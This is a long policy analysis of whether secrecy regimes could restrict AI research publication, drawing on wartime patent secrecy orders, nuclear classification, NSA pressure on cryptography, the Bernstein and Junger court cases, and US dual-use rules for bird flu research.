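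The second analysis asked whether other inventors built on the secret work. Later patents cite earlier ones they resemble, so Gross counted citations up to 1979. Because reviewers chose more important inventions, he compared secret patents with those that reviewers had considered and left open, within the same class and year. Among firms without research contracts, secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited. For secret patents from 1945, the gap had shifted by about 13 points in their favour. In a separate estimate, the 1945 patents received roughly 1.65 times as many citations as those from 1940.

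The gap was in citations by other companies. Firms kept citing their own secret inventions at the usual rate, as one would expect if secrecy caused the gap. Longer secrecy reduced citations from patents filed three to four years later, but the difference then faded. Gross calls this a "missing generation" of follow-on inventions.

Secrecy also delayed products. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. In 1944 and 1946 almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared, compared with about a tenth of those from other patents. By 1949 there was no significant difference.

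The orders seem to have kept inventions secret, as the government wanted. Gross traced 1,143 new word stems from the titles of wartime patents through other patents and Google's collection of scanned books. Until 1945 the words from secret patents were no more common than the rest, and then their use jumped. Ordinary military classification was hiding the same technology at the time, so the secrecy cannot be credited entirely to the orders. Gross warns that the total harm to American invention is unknown. The fields with the most orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

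### Do AI papers meet the same conditions?

In 1979, about 26 years after the first American hydrogen bomb test, only five countries had the weapon. Secrecy was one of several reasons. It was workable because outsiders found the key results of nuclear research hard to rediscover, officials could recognise secret information when they saw it, and nobody could use that information without rare and conspicuous facilities. The university group's paper from the earlier sections, on a training method that halves the computation needed for a given result, can serve as a test of whether AI research meets these conditions.

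**Rediscovery.** A missing idea could delay a weapons programme by years, as Warren's story of the French physicists suggests. But by 1979 this was less true than the government claimed, because a freelance writer and a private citizen had each worked out the secret without a security clearance.

Training methods are much easier to rediscover. Many take little computing power to develop, so a large number of groups can run the experiments, and all of them want to cut costs. Secret work can also leave visible evidence. Warren noted that the physicist G. I. Taylor calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Similarly, when a company sells a good AI model at an unusually low price, its rivals learn that there is a saving to look for. Some results stay secret longer, such as the private know-how that keeps a few developers well ahead of the rest in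 efficiency.

Bomb research is easy to recognize by features such as critical masses and methods for separating isotopes, and the law covers the whole subject. The Energy Department needed only two days to judge Morland's article. Even so, officials classified a letter about publicly available sources.

The halving paper has no such marks. It looks like hundreds of other papers on language models and would help a hospital as much as a weapons laboratory. Wartime patent reviewers did better than chance. The patents they put under secrecy orders later received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same class and year. But the reviewers were judging whether an invention would help the war effort or the enemy, which is much easier to see in a radar set than in a change to a training algorithm.

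**Facilities.** A reader of Morland's article would still have needed a large industry to build a bomb. Frontier AI development has a roughly similar requirement, thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and Scher and colleagues base their checks on it. Of the three conditions, this one holds best today. But better training methods steadily reduce the need for chips, while no article about bomb design could remove the need for plutonium or enriched uranium. Unlike enrichment plants, chips are also available to ordinary customers, who can rent them from cloud companies.

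The best case for treating AI like nuclear research covers only the rare method whose advantage grows with scale, as the Transformer's did, and leaves most papers alone. Only a few companies can test such a method in a very large run, so a secrecy rule would have to cover a few buildings and several thousand people, much as nuclear secrecy did. The secrecy could also be temporary. Warren thought that time alone could matter a great deal, and he mentioned Hitler's failure to get his V-1 and V-2 missiles working early enough to change the war. A two-year delay could be valuable if governments used it to set up chip monitoring. The wartime orders show that an office can keep thousands of inventions out of print for that long, and the firms it silenced were mostly private.

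However, the United States began with nearly all the bomb secrets because it had paid for the work and kept it secret from the start. No government is in that position with AI. The field developed in the open, foreign groups publish in it every day, and the work that the next method will build on is already in print. The wartime orders also worked alongside censorship and general classification. In peacetime, the government had a statute written for the purpose and a closely guarded design to protect, but it delayed the article only from March to November, and newspapers published the secret before then.

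The objections seem stronger for the halving paper, since a second group would probably find the method within months and the first group would have given up publication for little benefit. A new Transformer would be a better reason for secrecy, if reviewers could recognize it. In 2017, "Attention Is All You Need" reported experiments mainly on translation between languages, and the method's advantage at today's scale appeared only years later. Reviewers could reliably check a manuscript like that only by training a large model with the method, so the reviewing office would need its own very large computing cluster and would have to use it on every plausible candidate.

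## Cryptography papers and code

Cryptography, the study of secret codes, is a closer precedent for AI than the hydrogen bomb, because the government tried to control mathematics and software. A reader needed only a computer to use a cryptography paper. Until the 1970s, governments and armies did most of the serious work in the field. In the United States, most of it was done by the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones.

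In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published "New Directions in Cryptography". Older ciphers required both sides to share a secret key beforehand, but the paper's methods let two people who had never met communicate secretly over an open line. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), turned the idea into a practical system called RSA. About 7,000 people wrote in for a copy of their report. The NSA considered Diffie and Hellman's technique classified, although they had used no secret material, according to an internal NSA account cited by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in a history for Stanford's alumni magazine.

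According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the agency worried that foreign governments might learn that their codes were weak and adopt better ones, and that outsiders might publish principles that American code machines also used. Such machines stay in service for decades, so a single paper could do lasting damage.

### The letter to the engineers

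In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that articles on encryption fell under weapons export rules, and that the institute and its authors might face prosecution. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own initiative.

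Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer for advice. The lawyer thought publication was legal but admitted that somebody might read the law differently. He told Hellman that the university would defend him but could not pay any fine or go to jail for him. He also advised against letting two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own papers, because Stanford might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. In October Hellman gave the talks while the students stood beside him on stage, and the government took no action.

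Meyer's letter had no legal force, but it changed who spoke at a scientific meeting. Hellman had earlier tried to avoid topics that concerned the agency, but its staff would not tell him which ones they were. An office reviewing AI research could have the same difficulty telling researchers what to avoid, because a precise list of forbidden methods would show readers which methods work.

### Secrecy orders and research grants

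The government used its legal powers the following spring. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and the university applied for a patent through a foundation. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, describes the secrecy order Davida received six months later. Davida faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone but federal agents, and the order specified neither its duration nor how he could appeal. A group of Seattle inventors led by Carl Nicolai received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler.

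Both cases caused a public outcry, and the government lifted the orders within months. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error because the material was already in print. He had approved the Nicolai order himself. His reviewers had disagreed about it, and he believed that when in doubt the agency should "err on the side of national security". Afterwards the NSA required a board of senior employees to agree to any new order. By 1980 it had only seven in force, six of them on inventions more than forty years old.

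Research grants gave the NSA another way to influence cryptography research. In April 1977 two NSA officials told the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main funder of university science, that a presidential directive gave them control over cryptographic work. The foundation's lawyers had already looked for a law reserving such research to the NSA and found none. The foundation agreed to send the agency relevant grant proposals for technical comment, but refused to accept secret reviews. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Adleman and Rivest on security grounds and offered to fund the work itself. Adleman refused, fearing that the agency would classify his results.

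In December 1980, the NSF funded Adleman on the new condition that he report any result that might need classification and withhold publication for up to sixty days while officials reviewed it. MIT thought the clause conflicted with its policy and was unnecessary, since it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts. Rivest got his grant after MIT and the NSF agreed on different wording. A sixty-day delay would matter fairly little in AI. If methods improve 3× a year, the rest of the field becomes about 20 per cent more efficient in that time. But a grant condition applies only to researchers who accept the grant.

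The agency's reviewers, who were probably the best cryptographers in the country, also missed the most important result, RSA. They had approved an earlier proposal from Rivest, who used the grant to develop it. The internal NSA history cited by Corrigan-Gibbs states that his wording was too general for the agency to spot the threat, and suggests that the agency would otherwise have tried to stop the grant. An official reviewing an AI manuscript would at least have test results to go on, which a grant proposal lacks.

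### The voluntary review scheme

Inman convened a panel inside the NSA, which gave him three choices: do nothing, ask Congress for new powers, or seek voluntary cooperation. He told *Science* that he would like authority similar to the government's control over atomic secrets. According to the internal history, the bill the NSA proposed was "dead on arrival" because Congress wanted to free American trade from Pentagon controls and the Carter administration was worried about academic freedom.

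The remaining option was cooperation. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group with money from the NSF. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They first considered requiring authors to send the NSA every paper that met the agency's definition of cryptography. They rejected this partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was needed. None of them had sought a security clearance. The House committee also complained that by September 1980 the public members still had not received a Justice Department opinion on whether the export rules for cryptography were constitutional. The NSA's lawyers disagreed with that opinion.

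*Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981) recommended a trial. The NSA would consult the technical societies about which topics to cover, then invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would return each manuscript promptly with any proposed changes, deletions or delays, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Taking part would be voluntary for authors and journals, and they could ignore the result.

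Davida, the only member whose work the NSA had tried to keep secret, was also the only one to vote against the plan. He wrote a minority report opposing any restraint. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be a step towards a compulsory one, and that the agency would use the group's report to argue for government control.

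By 1982 authors had sent in about 46 papers. The NSA thought two of them affected national security, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with both outcomes. He does not say whether the authors changed their texts, so up to two papers may have been altered. The scheme lasted about a decade. Inman later recalled that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography multiplied.

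This record looks good, but the scheme was small and required little of anyone. Wallerstein thought cryptography was an unusual case. The field had a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewing agency used and understood cryptography, and few papers caused problems. AI today is a much larger field.

The NSA was not content either, because it worried that a "blockbuster" paper containing a radical breakthrough might slip through the system. The scheme was badly suited to catching one, since authors could decline to take part, and those who did take part had already sent their manuscripts to a journal. A voluntary scheme for AI papers would face the same problem, because the discoverers of a method as important as the Transformer would have the most to lose by taking part.

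### Code as a munition

Davida's fear came partly true through export law. The United States had treated cryptography as a munition since the 1950s, so exporting it required a licence. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how the government extended the rules to academic research, including talks at open meetings in the United States, because foreigners might be in the audience.

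By the 1990s the main dispute was over software. Under the rules that the Commerce Department took over from the State Department in 1996, putting encryption code on the internet counted as an export unless the author blocked foreign access. The same code needed a licence on a floppy disk but not in a printed book. Other software was exempt if it was publicly available, came from fundamental research or was already sold abroad, but encryption software was not.

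Officials judged each application by whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could not go to court, but they could appeal within the department, which only had to answer within a reasonable time.

### What the judges decided in *Bernstein*

Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He described it in a paper, a set of English instructions and a program of under four printed pages. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to export any of them. He sued, and in June 1995 the department explained that the rules covered the program and the instructions but not the paper.

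A federal trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled for Bernstein three times and in August 1997 barred the government from enforcing the encryption rules. Her order protected him and anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish Snuffle, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Two weeks later she suspended the order while the government appealed.

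On May 6, 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel upheld her ruling by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority found that three features together made the rules an unconstitutional prior restraint: they applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials boundless discretion and lacked procedural safeguards. It reasoned that cryptographers write source code for other people to read, much as mathematicians write equations. The government argued that code also controls a computer, but the majority held that a practical function does not remove the protection that expression would otherwise have.

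To decide which safeguards a licensing scheme for speech needs, they turned to *Freedman v. Maryland*, a Supreme Court case of 1965 about film censorship. It has three requirements:

- Any restraint before a decision must last only for a short, specified time.
- A court must be able to review the decision quickly.
- The censor must go to court to suppress the speech and must prove the case there.

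The encryption rules failed the first two. Judges disagree about whether the last applies to every licensing scheme, and the panel left that open. Inman had proposed much the same in a 1979 speech, saying that any limits on publishing cryptography should have clear criteria, place the burden of proof on the government and allow review by a judge.

The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it offered no opinion on object code, the strings of ones and zeros that a computer runs directly. It also did not decide whether national security could justify the restraint, because the government had not claimed that publishing Snuffle would cause immediate danger.

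Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to explain ideas, but thought most people want it for what it does, like any other tool. In his view, Bernstein could challenge how officials had treated him but not the rules as a whole. Judge Myron Bright, who voted with the majority, saw some merit in Nelson's argument and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

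On September 30, less than five months after the ruling, a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to have a larger panel rehear the appeal, and the order in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999) withdrew the opinion. The government changed its rules a few months later, and the larger panel never ruled. The opinion therefore binds no court, though a judge may still find its reasoning persuasive. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* calls Patel's 1997 decision the leading case on encryption and free speech, but a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges either.

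### What the judges decided in *Junger*

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. The printed first chapter of his textbook didn't need one, but an electronic copy would need one if it contained the restricted code. A trial judge ruled for the government, holding that source code was too functional for the First Amendment to protect.

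In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit unanimously reversed that ruling in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce*. The judges held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. They compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can.

The government had amended the export rules while the appeal was pending, so instead of striking them down, the court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether Junger could still challenge them. The judges said that the functional side of code matters when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it. They discussed intermediate scrutiny, a fairly lenient test that requires the government to show that a rule serves an important public interest, that the harm it addresses is real, and that the rule would directly reduce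 that harm. They added that national security can outweigh free speech, but that the evidence before them did not settle whether it did here.

The ACLU's *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous* celebrated the decision as a victory for everyone who wants intellectual freedom "free from government control". It was a victory in principle, but Junger still had no ruling that he could post his programs.

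### Would the same reasoning protect AI research?

An AI release can include a paper, source code and a trained model's weights, and the case for protecting each is different. The university group from the earlier sections, which has a method for halving the cost of training, could publish all three.

Papers have the strongest protection. Even in the 1990s the government gave up its claim to control Bernstein's paper. The Ninth Circuit panel had no doubt that requiring mathematicians to get a licence before publishing equations would be a prior restraint. It also remarked that government efforts aimed at stopping the flow of scientific ideas would seem to strike at the heart of the First Amendment. A ban on capabilities research has that declared aim. The opinion no longer has legal force, but Mark and Scher reached the same conclusion about classifying AI research.

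The group's training code would have some protection. *Junger* is binding law in the four states of the Sixth Circuit, which include Ohio and Michigan, but it allows the government to base its arguments on what the code does. Code may have less protection elsewhere. In 2001 another federal appeals court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at the program's function.

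The weights are the hardest to defend as speech. They are usually billions of numbers, and nobody can learn a training method by reading them. They resemble object code, on which the Ninth Circuit offered no opinion, and people download them mainly to run the model. But researchers also study weights to find out how models work, and the Sixth Circuit said that having a function should not by itself rule out protection. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to hold, at that early stage of the case, that even a chatbot's words are speech.

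The Supreme Court has also shown that it may defer to the government on national security when a law is not aimed at particular ideas. In January 2025 it upheld the law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied and used intermediate scrutiny. The government could seek the same treatment for a rule about releasing the weights of very large models. A rule about papers on training methods would be harder to defend, because an official would have to read each paper and decide whether its ideas were too useful to publish.

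Better procedures would solve only part of the government's legal problem. An American law that gave reviewers thirty days, defined the restricted methods narrowly and required officials to persuade a judge would meet most of the Ninth Circuit panel's objections. Copying the undefined terms and missing deadline of MIRI's Article VIII would repeat the faults the panel found. The *Freedman* safeguards, however, only make a censor act quickly and fairly, and the censor still needs a lawful ground for refusing. Maryland could ban obscene films, but a paper on efficient training is lawful speech. To suppress it, the government would probably have to prove the sort of direct and immediate danger that one trial judge found in the H-bomb article.

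### Why the government relaxed the rules

In January 2000 the Commerce Department kept a general licence requirement but exempted most retail encryption products and openly published source code. The lawsuits probably had some influence, since the government had lost repeatedly and faced a rehearing. Commercial pressure was probably at least as important. Banks, shops and internet users needed strong encryption by then, and American companies had to sell weaker versions of their software abroad and needed a licence even when foreign firms already offered an equivalent product.

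There is little sign that the controls delayed the ideas. Diffie and Hellman had published before Meyer wrote his letter, the Cornell symposium went ahead, and Rivest and Adleman kept their freedom to publish. The controls did harm individuals. Junger told the court that he had censored his own work for fear of breaking the rules, and Phil Zimmermann, who wrote a free encryption program called PGP, came under criminal investigation.

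Encryption spread much more slowly in practice. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments and others adopted it later than he had expected, so it damaged his agency less than he had feared. He attributed the delay to low demand outside governments. The NSA's influence over products may also have slowed adoption. In the 1970s it had urged IBM to shorten the secret key in the Data Encryption Standard, the cipher that banks would use, from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56, which made trying every key 256 times faster than with 64. Corrigan-Gibbs considers this influence over standards particularly effective. The export rules also kept strong encryption out of many products that Americans sold overseas.

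A new cipher threatened the NSA only after many people had installed it and used it properly, so controls on products could slow its spread long after the paper came out. A better AI training method can have an effect once a single company with enough chips uses it, which it can do in its next training run. Publication therefore matters more in AI, and controls that begin after it would be less effective.

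Inman later came to share Hellman's worry about weak civilian security. After thieves stole part of the F-35 fighter's design, he said that if he were deciding again, he would want to know how quickly researchers could make good encryption available to companies.

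## Dual-use research in the life sciences

Biologists call a study dual-use research of concern when it has a legitimate purpose, such as designing a vaccine, but somebody could readily misuse its results to cause serious harm, for example by designing a weapon. Since 2012 the US government has dealt with such studies mainly through conditions on its research grants, so officials review experiments before they start rather than manuscripts afterwards. It adopted these rules after a dispute over two bird flu papers, whose methods it had first tried to keep out of print.

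### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. Laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases by January 2012, and 340 of those patients had died. The virus did not spread between people, so most of the 577 had probably caught it directly from birds.

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison got a similar result with a hybrid virus that carried a bird flu protein. The US government had paid for both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

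Both papers then went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government. The board had no legal power over the journals, as Epstein explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025). It also had no precedent to follow, since nobody had ever withheld the results of an approved, publicly funded project after submission, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*.

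In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to publish only if the authors removed the details others would need to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the board's main fear was deliberate misuse, followed by accidents in laboratories copying the work. The board concluded that "the harm exceeded the benefits of publication".

Experts disagreed about how deadly H5N1 was. The death rate among confirmed cases was 59 per cent. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that the virologist Peter Palese thought the true rate was much lower, because doctors were counting only patients sick enough to reach hospital. Others defended a range of 30 to 80 per cent. Reviewers of an AI training method would not have even a disputed count of past cases to start from.

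### Why the government gave up on redaction

Under the board's plan, journals would print the conclusions, and researchers and health officials with a legitimate need would privately get the full details, including the methods. Someone would have to decide who qualified in every country with infected birds and send them the details securely. Ken Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that no good international mechanism for this existed and "no agency was willing to take it on".

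Selective sharing would be even harder for the university group's halving method. Health officials want flu data so they can stop a pandemic, but the people who most want a better training method are other AI developers, the readers a restriction would be meant to exclude.

In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva ended with a letter from 22 scientists and officials in 11 countries calling for full publication. The US government asked the board to review revised manuscripts, which gave more information about how the viruses spread. In March the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Most members now thought the research less dangerous than it had first seemed. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, about five months after the board's first vote, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

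In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They planned to pause for 60 days but continued for a year. The pause worked as well as it did because the field was small and the experiments needed special laboratories. A similar pause would be much harder to organise or check among AI researchers who test training methods on eight chips.

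The Dutch government told Fouchier that sending his manuscript to an American journal was an export under European Union rules on dual-use technology, so he needed a licence. He applied under protest and received one in April 2012. His employer went to court over whether the government could require it. In September 2013 a Dutch district court sided with the government, finding that the work did not count as the basic scientific research that the rules exempt. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, and the courts never finally settled the question.

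### The American rules, from 2012 to 2026

The biosecurity board proposed a general review of dual-use research in 2007. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, successive administrations did not officially respond to the proposal until the H5N1 papers appeared. The government issued a policy in March 2012, just after the board's second vote.

The US government's March 2012 policy on dual-use research covered unclassified, federally funded projects. It listed 15 pathogens and toxins, including H5N1, and seven experimental effects, such as making an agent easier to spread. If a proposed project involved a listed agent and a listed effect, the funding agency had to decide whether others could directly misapply the results. If so, the agency weighed the risks against the benefits and reviewed a plan to reduce the risks. It could refuse funding if no plan was good enough.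 It could also ask authors to cut details from a publication, but they could refuse. In September 2014, a second policy set rules for how universities and other institutions with federal life-science funding should oversee such projects themselves.

In 2013, the Department of Health and Human Services added a stricter test for experiments like Fouchier's. Before an agency could fund one, officials above it had to agree that the project met seven criteria. One was that the new virus could also arise through natural evolution. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important of the seven, because a virus that would never evolve naturally can cause a pandemic only if it escapes from the research. Another criterion was that researchers would share the results broadly, so a plan to keep them secret would have counted against a grant application.

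In 2014 federal laboratories had several safety lapses. Staff shipped live anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. That October the White House suspended new federal funding for studies expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more easily spread among mammals. Agency heads could make exceptions for urgently needed work. The suspension lasted until December 2017, while the government held two symposia, paid a contractor for a risk-benefit analysis and waited for new advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. AI methods that improved threefold a year would improve about thirtyfold in that time.

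The rules that replaced the pause in 2017 dropped the list of agents for the most dangerous work. Instead, a project needed high-level review if researchers could reasonably expect to create, by enhancement, a pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, whatever organism they started from. Some scientists objected that nobody can know an experiment's result in advance. Epstein replies that a review meant to prevent dangerous experiments cannot wait until they are finished.

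A 2024 policy merged the earlier ones and sorted projects into two categories. Category 1 expanded the older two-list review. Category 2 covered work expected to produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. The government broadened this category to include pathogens that might cause only moderate disease, and it no longer automatically exempted vaccine development and disease surveillance. The policy defined a "reasonably anticipated" outcome as one that experts in the field would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood". Epstein was surprised that the drafters dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle, and he worries that researchers could now justify almost any risk by pointing to what they might learn.

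The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (broadly, work that makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible) in China and certain other countries, and suspended that funding elsewhere until the new policy was ready. Grant holders who broke the rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

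The replacement took much longer than 120 days. Infection Control Today (2026) reported in August that a "Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research" would take effect in mid-November. The policy ends federal support for research that the government classifies as gain-of-function and adds oversight of some international collaborations. On that timetable, by December 2026 the government would no longer fund such experiments, which officials could approve one by one under the 2017 rules. It would still be acting through grants, so a scientist with other money could continue the research and publish it.

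### Four reviews in seven years

The health department reviewed only four proposals under its 2017 rules. It approved two after changes, funded only the harmless parts of the third, and rejected the fourth. Epstein writes that this surprised the people who helped write the policy.

A survey of biosafety professionals casts doubt on one explanation, that very little research of this kind exists. Of 361 respondents, 63 said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential. Several of them may work at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the definition. Epstein still thinks the answers point to dozens of institutions, so either many professionals do not understand the rule or most of the work escapes it.

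The rule depends on researchers and agencies recognising their own projects in it, and they can disagree in good faith. The best-known example involves the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research. It paid for work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology on hybrids of different bat coronaviruses. It decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 rules applied. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that this was gain-of-function research, and Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute responsible, insisted that it was not. Epstein traces the quarrel to the term itself. Paul meant any work that makes a virus more dangerous, while Fauci meant work that required special review. (The NIH says that the viruses in this project were genetically too different to have become the one that causes COVID-19.)

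The NIH grant also required the researchers to stop and report if any hybrid grew to more than ten times the concentration of the unmodified virus. Anyone can check a numerical limit like that without agreeing on what "gain-of-function" means. But the NIH depended on the grant holder to report the results, and in 2021 it complained that the grant holder had reported such a result late, which the grant holder disputed.

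### What the rules did to research

The best measurements concern a different set of laws, those on "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins on a government list. Congress tightened these laws after the anthrax letters of 2001. People who keep select agents must register, pass background checks and account for their samples, no matter who funds the work.

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared research on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, before and after 2002. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium not on the select agent list, as a control. For each pathogen, they divided the number of papers by the amount of US research funding spent. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) reports the results.

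| Pathogen | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7× |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3× |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5× |

Papers on the control also became more expensive, so the laws don't account for all of the increase. Dividing by the control's increase leaves a rise of about 3.7× for anthrax and 1.5× for Ebola. Even these figures may be too high, because Congress sharply increased biodefence funding after 2001, and a sudden increase in funding usually buys fewer papers per dollar. Dias and colleagues also could not match particular grants to particular papers.

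By other measures the two fields did well. After 2002, more scientists published on anthrax and Ebola, more newcomers joined, and more organisations worked together. The laws did not concentrate the work in a few privileged institutions, though Dias and colleagues had expected them to. But authors came and went faster than in the control field. Work with foreign co-authors grew for Ebola but shrank for anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The decline in anthrax collaboration may be a chilling effect, since the strictest controls apply to dangerous strains, which these researchers did not have.

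Scientists complained mostly about time and paperwork. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, says some researchers told her that their work took twice as long and that money meant for experiments was spent on guards, cameras and walls. Laboratories also had to record the volumes they moved from one container to another. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, got clearance for her top-security laboratory in about a month in 1998, but by 2010 new staff were waiting six to nine months.

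An office that reads AI papers would not require guards or walls, so the fivefold figure does not carry over, though the waiting might.

Nobody appears to have measured the effects of the 2014 funding pause in a comparable way. Most of the evidence comes from personal accounts. The NZ Herald reported that Troy Sutton had just finished bird flu studies under several layers of government review when the pause began, and that he told his wife it might be time to leave academic research. He stayed, and opened his own laboratory at Penn State in 2017.

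The pause may also have affected research it was not meant to restrict. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that studies that make a pathogen more capable use the same procedures as studies that make one less capable, and that both often appear in the same paper. Rules on the first kind would therefore affect the second. CSET also found that researchers with American affiliations contributed to about half of the publications of both kinds between 2000 and mid-2022, so an American funding rule could have little effect on the other half.

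### Applying the framework to language models

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), researchers at the French atomic energy commission (CEA), proposed treating research on large language models as dual-use research of concern. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, they wrote an AI version of each of the seven effects that the biosecurity board had listed in 2007.

| Effect in biology | Version for language models |
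|---|---|
| Makes an agent or toxin more harmful | People use models for persuasive disinformation, deepfakes or stronger cyberattacks |
| Weakens immunity or vaccines | Models advance faster than countermeasures such as watermarks and fact-checking tools |
| Helps an agent resist treatment or avoid detection | Models behave in ways that developers cannot predict or detect |
| Makes an agent more stable or easier to spread | Models disguise malicious code or text and produce it faster than people can control |
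| Changes which hosts an agent can infect | Cheaper models let more people misuse them |
| Makes a population more susceptible | People and professions come to depend on AI-generated content |
| Creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | Models develop new abilities that lead to new kinds of harm |

Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that powerful generative AI research belongs under the dual-use research framework, though they do not want to prohibit it. They recommend that developers test models for intentional and accidental harm, publish the results with the model, use better training data, and add hidden watermarks to output. They also recommend that developers avoid filtering language until it becomes bland, and agree with others in the supply chain on who is responsible for what. None of these measures requires an official to approve a grant or a paper. They think the dual-use label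 itself would have political value because it would show that governments take the technology seriously.

They argue that the framework did little to change scientific practice in biology, partly because guidelines asked scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", across fourteen kinds of damage. They expect similar trouble with AI, where the benefits of a general-purpose model are hard to measure and strict rules would fall hardest on small or little-known research teams.

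Computer scientists have also suggested regulating themselves. In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) surveyed people who work on language processing and proposed a checklist that conferences could add to their ethics forms. Of the respondents, 77 per cent considered dual use important to their research, but only 46 per cent thought about it often, and about a third did nothing to prevent misuse. Few gave it much thought once they had submitted a paper. Only 48 people completed the survey, nearly all of them in Europe and North America, and they were probably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues.

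The checklist by Kaffee and colleagues would not help with the worry behind MIRI's treaty. They define dual use as the malicious reuse of work that was not meant to cause harm. The halving method could bring superintelligence closer without anyone intending harm, so its developers could fill in the checklist honestly and have nothing to declare.

### A list of experiments without a list of agents

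The 2012 US policy on dual-use research covered an experiment only if it involved one of 15 listed agents and could be expected to produce one of seven listed effects. The effects alone were too broad, since making an organism easier to spread could describe a brewer's work on a hardier yeast. With both lists, a university clerk could rule out nearly all biology research in minutes.

The version for language models lists only the effects. The method in the halving paper makes models cheaper, so the paper matches the fifth row of the table, but so does every other paper on efficiency, including one that saves five per cent. Several of the other rows describe what finished models do to society, so a reviewer could not apply them to a training method.

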